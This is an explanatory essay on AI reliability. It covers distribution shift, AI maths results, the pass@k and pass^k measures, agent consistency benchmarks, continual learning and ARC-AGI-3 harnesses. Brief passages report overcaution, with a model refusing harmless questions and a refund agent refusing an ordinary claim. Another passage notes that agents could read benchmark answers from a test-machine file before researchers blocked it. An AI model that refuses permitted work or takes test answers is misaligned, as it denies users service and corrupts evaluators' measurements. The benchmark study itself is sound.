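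RoBERTa's broad pretraining did not prevent this failure. Radford and colleagues found the same problem when they adapted CLIP to ImageNet. Narrow training after broad training produced a model suited to the narrow data. Such training can also harm performance on unrelated tasks. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a model with a billion weights to reproduce the distribution of people's answers in a game show. The model improved on new questions of that kind but lost much of its ability to write creatively.

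Most of these results come from small models. The Llama, Qwen and RoBERTa models are far smaller than leading commercial systems, and GPT-4o mini and GPT-5-thinking-nano are cheap versions of such systems. GPT-4.1 is the exception, but OpenAI released it in 2025 and has since replaced it with much stronger models. None of these studies tested a frontier model from late 2026. Such a model would probably lose fewer points to typos than the three in the table, but the table gives no reason to expect it to lose none.

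### Problems that nobody had solved

Recent results in mathematics show that AI models can do more than repeat what is in their training data, though some people conclude from failures like these that they can't.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He showed that a grid gives many such pairs and conjectured that no other arrangement does much better. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved this conjecture and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, also describes the result as correct but raises concerns about how mathematicians check proofs and credit ideas.

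The proof connects algebraic number theory with discrete geometry, two fields with little in common. Even a shortened version of the model's reasoning runs to more than 75,000 words, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动* (Nan, 2026). Most mathematicians had assumed that Erdős was right and had tried to prove his conjecture. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems and had criticised OpenAI's earlier claims about them, attributed the result to the model's persistence with approaches that people tend to abandon as a waste of time. He also stressed that human researchers took part in the work.

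A second case came from algebra. The Jacobian conjecture states that if a map defined by polynomials changes volumes by the same non-zero factor at every point, another polynomial map can undo it. By July 2026 a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that anyone can verify the counterexample extremely quickly, but that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it.

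These results are unusually clean evidence because nobody had the answers, so the training data could not have contained them. When a model passes an exam, outsiders can rarely rule out that possibility.

They are still evidence about a particular kind of novelty. The solution was new, but the question was short, precise and written in language common in textbooks, and the rules of algebra don't change between training and use. A refund claim usually has an ordinary solution, but the message may be garbled, incomplete or affected by last week's policy. Mathematicians also need only one proof that passes checking, however many attempts failed, whereas every failure costs an airline money.

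The problems that AI has solved may not be typical of mathematics either. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (August 2026) reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from Erdős's problems, and that mathematicians were examining what makes those problems unusual. But the successes are not confined to Erdős's problems, since the Jacobian conjecture is not one of them.

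### What does "out-of-distribution" mean for a general model?

For the cow detector, one could look through the training pictures and count how many show a beach. But developers of the leading language models don't publish their training data, and there is too much of it for anyone to read in full.

Whether an input is new depends on how finely one describes it. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10^30 possible sequences of ten words, so most long messages are new if one requires an exact match, but hardly any are if the description is just "a customer complaint in English". The disproof of Erdős's conjecture was absent from the training data, while number theory and geometry were surely present. All of these descriptions are correct, so people who don't choose one in advance can explain any result. They can call an input out-of-distribution if the model fails on it, and assume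 that the training data contained something similar if the model succeeds.

To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers need a measure of novelty that doesn't depend on whether the model succeeded. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this by controlling the training data themselves. With a commercial model, a tester can use events or solutions more recent than its training data. Measures of distance between two sets of texts are easier to apply, but the one Seegmiller and Preum used predicted poorly which shifts did the most harm.

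How well a model handles something new also depends heavily on whether it is a new fact, a new combination of known skills, or a new kind of input.

No model has access to a new fact, such as the changed rule on renumbered flights, until someone puts it in the prompt or updates the model. How well models use such information is a separate question.

Results on new combinations are mixed. The unit distance proof is a major success, but CLIP models have done much worse. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested whether they could recognise a class of object in a style in which they had seen only other classes, such as a sketch of a chair when the training data included sketches of dogs but not of chairs. They could do so only when their training data covered a variety of styles. In some cases they did even worse than on a style that was new to them,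 perhaps because they had learned to associate the style with the classes they had seen in it. GPT-4.1's results on the altered competition problems fall between these two, since the methods were familiar but the changed logic required using them differently.

New kinds of input, such as handwritten digits for CLIP or error-filled transcripts for Llama, still cause losses in accuracy that a competent person would mostly avoid. Repairing them can take fairly little new data. A small number of drawings helped a model trained on many photographs, and Shen and colleagues improved their detectors with just ten labelled examples of each class from a new source. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detectors then caught 69% of machine texts, up from 59%, compared with about 80% on familiar sources. But someone has to notice the new kind of input first, and the original detectors' confidence scores gave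 no sign of it. They rated 99.4% of their answers on unfamiliar sources as almost certain, and 31% of those answers were wrong.

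## Why can a model solve a task once and fail it the next time?

Not every failure comes from an unfamiliar input. The refund agent refused an ordinary claim, made eleven hours after booking, and then paid it when the customer sent the same message again, although the model and the policy hadn't changed.

The difference comes from the way a language model writes. It produces one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every candidate i a score z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

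P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over all candidates and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose there are only two candidates, "approve" and "refuse", and "approve" scores higher by 1. At a temperature of 1 the model writes "approve" 73% of the time, and at 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, it always picks the higher score. An agent makes hundreds of such choices before it decides a claim. If an early one leads it to look up the date of the flight instead of the date of the booking, it may reach the wrong decision.

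An agent's results can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero, the setting that should make it repeat itself exactly. Rabanser and colleagues used that setting wherever the model allowed it, and the results still varied. One cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. The order in which a server adds numbers can depend on how many other requests it is handling. If two words have nearly equal scores, a difference that small can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change.

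For most purposes, the probability p that a model succeeds on a task under given settings is enough to describe its results. The model almost always succeeds if p is close to 1 and almost always fails if p is close to 0. If p is in between, it succeeds on some attempts and fails on others.

### Two agents with the same accuracy

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and the second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. Kelly and colleagues trace pass@k to a 2021 paper on models that write code, and pass^k to the 2024 paper that introduced the airline test. If the attempts are independent,

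pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes,

pass^k = p^k.

For a set of tasks, one calculates the value for each task and takes the average.

Suppose two agents each attempt ten kinds of refund claim. Agent A always gets the same eight right and the other two wrong. Agent B gets each of the ten right with probability 0.8. The last row of this table shows outcome consistency, a measure from Rabanser and colleagues that averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's probability of getting a task right. It equals 1 if every task always has the same outcome, and 0 if p is 0.5 for every task.

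| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a single attempt | 80% | 80% |
| pass@4 | 80% | 99.8% |
| pass^4 | 80% | 41% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The two agents are the extreme cases. An agent with 80% accuracy can have a pass^4 anywhere from 41% to 80%, so you can't tell from an ordinary test score how consistently it solves the same task.

Both agents make the same number of mistakes, but agent A is better because its mistakes are predictable. Testing A once on each kind of claim reveals the two kinds it gets wrong, and a clerk can take those over. The same test of agent B wouldn't show which claims it will get wrong next. If the airline had to pay for each mistake and couldn't do anything about them, it would have no reason to prefer either agent.

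B's customers can at least try again after a wrong refusal, but fraudsters can also resubmit an invalid claim until B approves it. If B wrongly approves an invalid claim one time in five, someone who submits it five times has a 67% chance of being paid.

In practice, nobody knows p, so researchers estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in five of six runs. There are 15 ways to choose four of those runs, and five of them exclude the failed run, so the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Every group of four contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100%.

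### When one success is enough

In mathematics, pass@k is usually the relevant measure. If a model finds a proof in only 1% of its attempts, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one. The failed attempts only use computing time, provided that someone can recognise the proof that works, and often a computer can do this. Kelly and colleagues cite a November 2026 formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof.

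When an airline's agent decides a refund claim, its decision determines whether the customer gets paid. To run the agent 500 times on a claim and keep the right decision, the airline would need a checker that can identify the right decision. Because the question is yes-or-no, that checker could decide the claim itself. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, but checking most refund decisions isn't much easier than making them.

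Unattended work therefore needs nearly every attempt to succeed. An agent that decides each claim correctly with probability 0.99 gets through a hundred claims without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 0.9999, it does so 99% of the time. The same multiplication applies to the steps within one long task. A model can settle an open conjecture and still be unfit to pay refunds, because a p noticeably above zero may be enough for the conjecture, while refunds need a p close to 1.

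A high pass@k suggests that an agent might be improved. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the gap between one attempt and many as solutions the model can produce, but not consistently. But it warns that pass@k doesn't predict or limit what a model will achieve after training. Further training can make such solutions more common, as it did in Tsilivis and colleagues' parity experiment.

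### Repeated attempts at office work and programming

The gap between the two measures is large in recent tests of agents. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 tasks in simulated business software, with 20 tries per task. The model Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but it solved only 17.6% in all 20 tries (its pass^20). The highest pass^20 of any model tested was 47.5%, for Claude Opus 5.

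These figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because using 20 attempts makes capability easy to show and reliability hard to show. An agent that succeeds on a task 5% of the time has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts, which is all that pass@20 requires, while pass^20 requires success on every attempt, which an agent with a 95% success rate would achieve only 36% of the time.

In the same test, GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single attempts, with 58.3%, but second on pass^20, with 46.9%. An agent with a 58.3% chance of success on every task would have a pass^20 of about 0.002%. Astra is therefore much more like agent A than agent B. Most of its successes were on tasks it could nearly always do, and most of its failures were on tasks it could seldom do. An airline might reasonably choose it over an agent with a slightly higher single-attempt score.

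Programming agents show the gap within three attempts. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, scores were two to three times as high when one success in three attempts was enough (pass@3) as when all three had to succeed (pass^3). *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 17 engineering simulation tasks, and the best combination of model and software reached a pass^3 of 78.8%.

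Some tasks are more prone to intermittent failure than others. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks five times each and found that scores on the typical task hardly changed, while scores on a minority varied widely. Of the 24 tasks that agents passed at least once, they passed only 12 every time. When the repeats differed from the result a benchmark had recorded, they tended to be worse if the recorded run had succeeded and better if it had failed. These two effects nearly cancelled, so the average score looked stable. A vendor's list of tasks passed in a single run therefore partly reflects luck, even if the overall score is accurate.

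Some failures repeat on every attempt. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, gave them three attempts per task. In one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 (the share of tasks solved on all three attempts) equaled its pass@3 (the share solved at least once), so any task it failed once, it failed all three times. In another group, 11 of 13 agents solved no task on all three attempts.

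### Humanity's First Exam

Failures on business and programming tasks might be expected, since these tasks are often hard. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues, which Google DeepMind published in November 2026, is a test of easy questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

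The test has 136 families of four prompts, each with an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on every prompt, without tools. Their strictest measure is the probability that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of a family's four prompts four times. They estimate this from the model's 24 runs on each family.

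| Model | Single attempt | At least 1 of 4 on the same prompt | All 4 on the same prompt | All 16 in the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

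Small differences between models in the first column become large ones in the last. Opus 5.5 trails Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts and by 29.4 points over 16 attempts. Opus lost some of its points by refusing to answer harmless questions in 1.6% of its runs. If those runs had counted as correct, it would have scored 67.4%.

Astra's row shows almost no intermittent failure. The model nearly always failed on about 11 of the 544 prompts and nearly always succeeded on the rest. Those prompts are enough to make it fail about ten families, which accounts for the missing 7.6%. If Astra had a 97.8% chance of success on every prompt, it would pass a whole family only 70% of the time, and at least one of four attempts at a prompt would almost always succeed. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on families came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs, and half from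 prompts with mixed results.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of capability, because the best ones succeed at least once in nearly every family of prompts. This is a weak standard, because a model can meet it by always solving three prompts in a family and never solving the fourth. Astra's prompt-level results suggest that it does lack some capability, since more attempts hardly help on the few prompts it gets wrong.

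The models' failures usually show brittleness rather than the lack of a whole skill. Each family has four prompts that set nearly the same task. When one of the 12 best models failed any prompt in a family, it usually failed only one and solved the other three in all six runs. Failing one prompt was only a weak sign that a model would fail a similar one.

Different companies' models also tend to fail on the same prompt. In one family of four prompts about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed runs, while the other three prompts together accounted for 11. The models may share a weakness that this picture exposes, or the variant may be harder. Kelly and colleagues checked the variant by hand for ambiguity, but they tested people only on the original questions, so nobody knows how often people get it wrong.

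### Where the errors are, and what more reasoning does

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). An AI model assigned these causes, so the shares are approximate, though a second model from another company put the visual share at 72%. Of the wrong answers, 40% were off by one or had a single wrong element.

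Another 8% of the wrong answers were answers to a different question. The model gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle after the researchers had changed a key condition, or it accepted a false premise. In these cases it used familiar wording as a shortcut, much as an image model can use the landscape behind cows to recognize them.

Most current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much they write. Extra reasoning helped a great deal with text and symbols and much less with pictures. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.1% of task families at low effort and 97.5% at high effort. On vision tasks, its pass rate rose from 66.8% to 69.9%. If a model has misread the picture, further reasoning starts from the wrong facts.

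More reasoning made Astra more reliable on prompts it could already solve sometimes, but didn't help it solve new ones. Its chance of getting at least one of four attempts right was 97.9% at both low and highest effort, while its chance of getting all four right rose from 90.7% to 97.5%. Gemini 4 Neon, however, did about as well at low effort as at its highest.

### Were the questions fair?

The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong in four attempts, and they selected the variants in a similar way. The prompts are therefore not a sample of what people ask, and Astra's accuracy on everyday questions is probably higher than its 97.8% on this test. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, so the selection was based on their predecessors' errors rather than their own. It still filled the test with the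 kinds of question that are difficult for language models.

People did less well in the comparison than the title implies. Four people answered each original question once, with pen and paper but no calculator, and they were right 90.8% of the time. At that rate, 16 independent attempts would all succeed only about 21% of the time. But people's mistakes may not be independent. If each person always got the same prompts wrong, and no family contained more than one of those prompts, the figure would be 63%. No one answered the same question twice, so there is no measurement of which figure is closer to the truth.

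The 90.8% figure is favourable to people, because Kelly and colleagues had already dropped every question that more than one of the four people missed. Before that, people were right 80.3% of the time. Astra's 92.4% over 16 attempts is probably better than most people would manage on this test, so the result is poor evidence that the best models are less reliable than people at simple tasks.

It is better evidence that models and people fail at different things. People did best on the vision questions and worst on mathematics and rules, while the models did the reverse. A manager who knows where clerks usually make mistakes would therefore look for a model's mistakes in the wrong places.

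### Fifteen agents over two years

The exam consists of single questions, whereas an agent also has to use tools and talk to customers. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of such tasks. One was the corrected 26-task airline test. The other was GAIA, which has 165 questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds.

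Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then had a language model reword each task five ways, with the abbreviations and typos of real users ("latest census pls"). They also made tools fail at random and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. For each change, they divided the new accuracy by the original accuracy and counted any ratio above 1 as 1.

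Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but reliability rose only a little. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to the changes, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives scores from 0.69 to 0.87 for agents whose accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. Reliability improved moderately on the airline test and barely on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended.

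An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so this finding is easy to misread. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, scored 0.80 on outcome consistency, and no agent scored above 0.87. Princeton University's results pages for *Claude 3 Haiku* and *GPT-5.2* show that the first model, from 2024, solved 20.5% of the airline tasks with a consistency of 0.76, while the second, from December 2025, solved 60.3% with a consistency of 0.80. The newer model is far more useful, and its pass^k must be much higher, yet it is only slightly more consistent. The study supports the claim that agents have not become much more repeatable, but not the claim that they have become no more dependable at getting work done.

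The measure also depends on how it is calculated. An earlier version counted any task with mixed results as zero, which the researchers corrected after readers pointed it out. With only five runs, the corrected formula tends to overstate agents' consistency. Agent B, whose true consistency is 0.36, would score 0.49 on average.

Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when the researchers injected faults into their tools, but the test was mild. It triggered a fault in 20% of calls, and according to the published procedure, the software then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so an agent would encounter a fault in only about 2% of its calls.

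Rewording the tasks reduced accuracy more. Only two of the 15 agents kept 95% of their accuracy, and the worst kept 76%. Most leading models handled reworded airline tasks well, and the larger losses came on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading does little harm in the airline tasks because the airline's software allows only a few sensible actions, but on an open question it can lead the agent to start a completely different web search.

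The agents also tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, and so more ways to differ from one run to the next.

Intermittent failure would matter less if agents could predict which tasks they were likely to get wrong. Recent models have become better at estimating their overall success rate, but have improved less at distinguishing the tasks they will get right from those they will get wrong. The AUROC of their confidence ratings, which measures this ability, ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. On the GAIA benchmark, some of the newest models did worse on this measure than older ones.

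The study has several limits. It covers two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and the airline part uses 26 tasks. A temperature of zero may make agents look more repeatable than they are in ordinary use. While preparing the final version, the researchers found that agents could get the answers to GAIA from a file on the test machine or from public websites, and blocked both. Above all, the newest models in the study are from spring 2026. GPT-6 Astra's results on business tasks suggest that some later models are steadier, but those results come from a different test with a different measure.

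### Does enough accuracy force consistency?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be studied separately from accuracy. They accept the objection that a model that is always right is also always consistent, but consider it irrelevant in practice because agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones.

Raising an agent's accuracy far enough also makes it consistent, even if consistency wasn't the goal, because accuracy limits inconsistency even when accuracy is well below 100%. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%.

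How reliable a model needs to be depends on the work. A model with 99% accuracy has an 85% chance of answering the same question correctly 16 times in a row if it is equally likely to fail on any question, and a 99% chance if it always fails on the same 1% of questions. An airline with 10,000 claims would make about 100 wrong decisions in either case, and could avoid them cheaply only if they fell on a few recognisable kinds of claim.

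The minimum of 0.96 also holds only where the 99% does, which may be only for the wording, tools and policy in the test.

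## Can current systems adapt to a context that changes?

Airlines change their policies and software while an AI agent is in service, and customers find new ways to word their claims. A newly hired clerk also starts without knowing these things, but learns them on the job. Critics have argued for decades that machines can't learn this way, although their explanation of what machines lack has changed.

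### From common sense to learning

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people know which facts matter because they are already familiar with the situation. A program that follows rules would need further rules to recognise the situation, then more rules to decide when those apply, and so on without end.

Expert systems were programs that applied rules collected from specialists, and one of them, MYCIN, recommended antibiotics. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), the computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out that MYCIN would recommend only two weeks of tetracycline for cholera, although the patient would probably die long before the bacteria were gone. He called such systems brittle because they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had planned and usually didn't detect when a problem was outside their limits.

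McCarthy wanted to give programs common-sense knowledge. John Holland, who developed genetic algorithms, proposed in *Escaping Brittleness* (1986) that programs should learn instead. In his design, rules compete to act, rules that lead to rewards grow stronger, and the program creates new rules from the strongest ones while it runs.

Today's language models have much of the knowledge that MYCIN lacked, including that cholera patients need fluids. They acquired it by learning, as Holland recommended, but they normally stop learning once released. Critics now complain less about gaps in the models' knowledge than about their failure to learn during use.

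François Chollet, a software engineer, built a definition of intelligence around this ability in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined it as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form,

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)].

Generalisation difficulty measures how far the situations a system must handle differ from those it has practised. Priors are what it knew before it started, and experience is the practice it needed. If one clerk masters the refund policy after 20 claims and an equally knowledgeable colleague needs 2,000, the first clerk is more intelligent at this task, even if both end up equally accurate. A developer can raise a system's skill with enough training data, so a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense.

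Chollet also created a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The rule is different in every puzzle. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that OpenAI's models went from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

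### The argument about learning on the job

Six months later, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that such progress left out the ability to learn over time. He had tried to get language models to do small jobs such as rewriting transcripts. They could do the work, but he still hired a person, because a model couldn't learn his preferences and improve. He compared training a model this way to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after a mistake and leaving written instructions for the next one. He estimated that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

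Dwarkesh Patel thinks large companies make little use of language models because the models lack basic abilities, not because managers are stodgy, according to a summary quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel about the importance of learning on the job, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful that developers would solve the problem.

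One can state the argument as follows:

1. The contexts in which people use AI keep changing.
2. The weights of a deployed model are fixed.
3. A model can adapt through its prompt and stored notes, but this adaptation is shallow or soon lost.
4. Its performance therefore falls behind that of a person who learns on the job.

Contexts change at very different rates. The US policy on renumbered flights changed in a day, while tumours look much the same from year to year. A context can also cause problems without changing, as Patel's transcripts show. His preferences may be stable, but they aren't in any training data, so each new session starts without them.

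A model's behaviour can change even though developers generally leave its weights alone between releases. Its answer to a customer's message also depends on the rest of the prompt, such as the policy and the record of the conversation. Changing that material can change how the model answers the same message, just as a computer can run a new program without new circuits. Whether current systems can adapt therefore depends mostly on how much they can learn from the rest of the prompt, and how long they can keep what they learn.

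### What each method can retain

In-context learning means adapting to information in the prompt without changing the weights. Before a transformer writes each word, it scores how relevant the earlier words are and combines information from the most relevant ones. If the prompt contains five renumbered flights with the decisions under the new policy, the model can apply the same pattern to a sixth. This adaptation lasts only while the examples remain in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once.

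An agent with external memory writes notes to a file that it can read in later conversations. It keeps only the information it selected for its notes, and a mistaken note can mislead it for months. Retrieval suits larger collections, with no limit on their size. The software searches the airline's documents for passages relevant to a claim and adds them to the prompt. But if the search finds the right passage for 90% of claims and the model applies it correctly in 95% of those, the model correctly applies the new rule in only 85.5% of the decisions it should affect.

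Test-time training changes a model's weights using examples available when the task arrives. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small transformer from scratch on the example pairs of the puzzles it was about to solve, with the answers hidden. Each puzzle had its own set of learned numbers, so the network could share skills between puzzles while keeping their rules separate. The run took an hour and a half on a single graphics card, and the model solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% of the harder ARC-AGI-2. The method shows that keeping weights fixed is a design choice, but it relies on worked examples, which most office tasks don't come with.

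Continual learning is the most ambitious method. It means updating a model from new experience after deployment without losing what it knew. The difficulty is that the same weights serve many skills. Suppose a simple program adds up three weights, one for each feature of a refund claim, and pays if the total is positive:

score = a · (airline changed the flight) + b · (flight cancelled) + d · (flight renumbered),

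where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. At first a = 1 and b = d = 0, so cancelled and renumbered flights both score 1 and the program pays for both. Under the new policy, renumbered flights should score −1. If the airline trains only on those, gradient descent changes a and d equally, because both contribute equally to the error. It stops at a = 0 and d = −1. A renumbered flight now scores −1, as it should, but a cancelled flight scores 0, and the program no longer knows whether to pay. The new training data didn't contain a single cancelled flight.

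In such a program, a training step on one example changes the score of another in proportion to the features they share. Some weights satisfy both policies, such as a = 1 and d = −2, but nothing steers training toward them unless the training data also include old claims. Psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect in neural networks in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. Their network learned sums with the number 1, then stopped answering them correctly as it was trained on sums with the number 2.

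Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, or putting the new skill in a small separate set of weights. But someone has to keep the old data or decide which skills to protect, and a general model has far more skills than anyone can list. An airline would also have to retest the agent on the old kinds of claim after each update.

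### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is the most direct test so far of how well a system adapts without changes to its weights. It consists of simple games without instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to discover what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the number of actions the player needs on each level with a human baseline. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.

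When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best score by a leading model was 0.51%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, based on 160 recorded attempts, gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 7.8%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines the official harness, the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. It reports that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, which is room for about 42 screens at one character per cell.

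When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to all customers, were not made for the test, and are disclosed with the results and the cost.

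Zeng and colleagues built a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against everything it has seen so far, and use the program to plan its moves. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, and a pair of Anthropic models scored 98.98%. The procedure was somewhat generous, because any game with a score below 80 got a second run with a stronger model or setting, and the better result counted. The harness's designers also supplied the method of learning. Still, nobody changed the weights, and a second run can't account for a rise of 82 points.

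By September a model could do much of this by itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra turned unfamiliar games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. ARC Prize tested Astra on non-public games with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long records.

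| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |

Other developers have caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, all from November 2026. Scores are lower with the Standard harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 81.2% for Fable 5.2, the best so far, and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

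ARC Prize found that people can solve every game in this test, but OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public set. The baseline was originally the second-best person on each level, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made some scores depend on a lucky early choice. A comparison with ordinary players is more informative, and Astra needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels.

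So adaptation through the prompt is not always shallow. The best models can enter an unfamiliar game, work out its rules and win it in fewer moves than most people, without any change to their weights. But the table also supports part of Patel's argument. Astra scored 36 to 60 points lower when it had to rely on its own notes than when it kept its reasoning. The notes left out something useful, much as written instructions leave out what the last saxophone student had learned.

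Agents can close some of this gap by keeping better notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, which remain when the context window fills up and a new one starts. The agent uses an open model, compressed to run on one graphics card without internet access, and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of this year's competition. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place for the best paper with a system that keeps the complete history of a game and lets the model search it with code. This avoids having to decide in advance what will matter.

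Many models still lack this ability. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, scored 2.82%. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so skill at inferring a rule from given examples doesn't guarantee skill at finding out what to do. Frieder's result suggests a better harness would help some of these models. But an airline that picks a cheap model to handle refunds can't assume it will adapt as well as the leading ones.

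### How much of the success is new learning?

Chollet's definition of intelligence adjusts for priors and experience, but the test measures only part of each. It counts the actions a model takes in a game, but not the training it had beforehand. Developers can prepare a model using the 25 public games and any number of similar games they invent. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles before it achieved its record score. In November 2026, the rules of the hidden games may be new to a model that is already familiar with this type of game.

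The earlier tests had a similar history. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 20 cents each. A year later the winner solved 91.25%. That rise reflects both a better general ability to adapt and two years of work on one kind of puzzle, but the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

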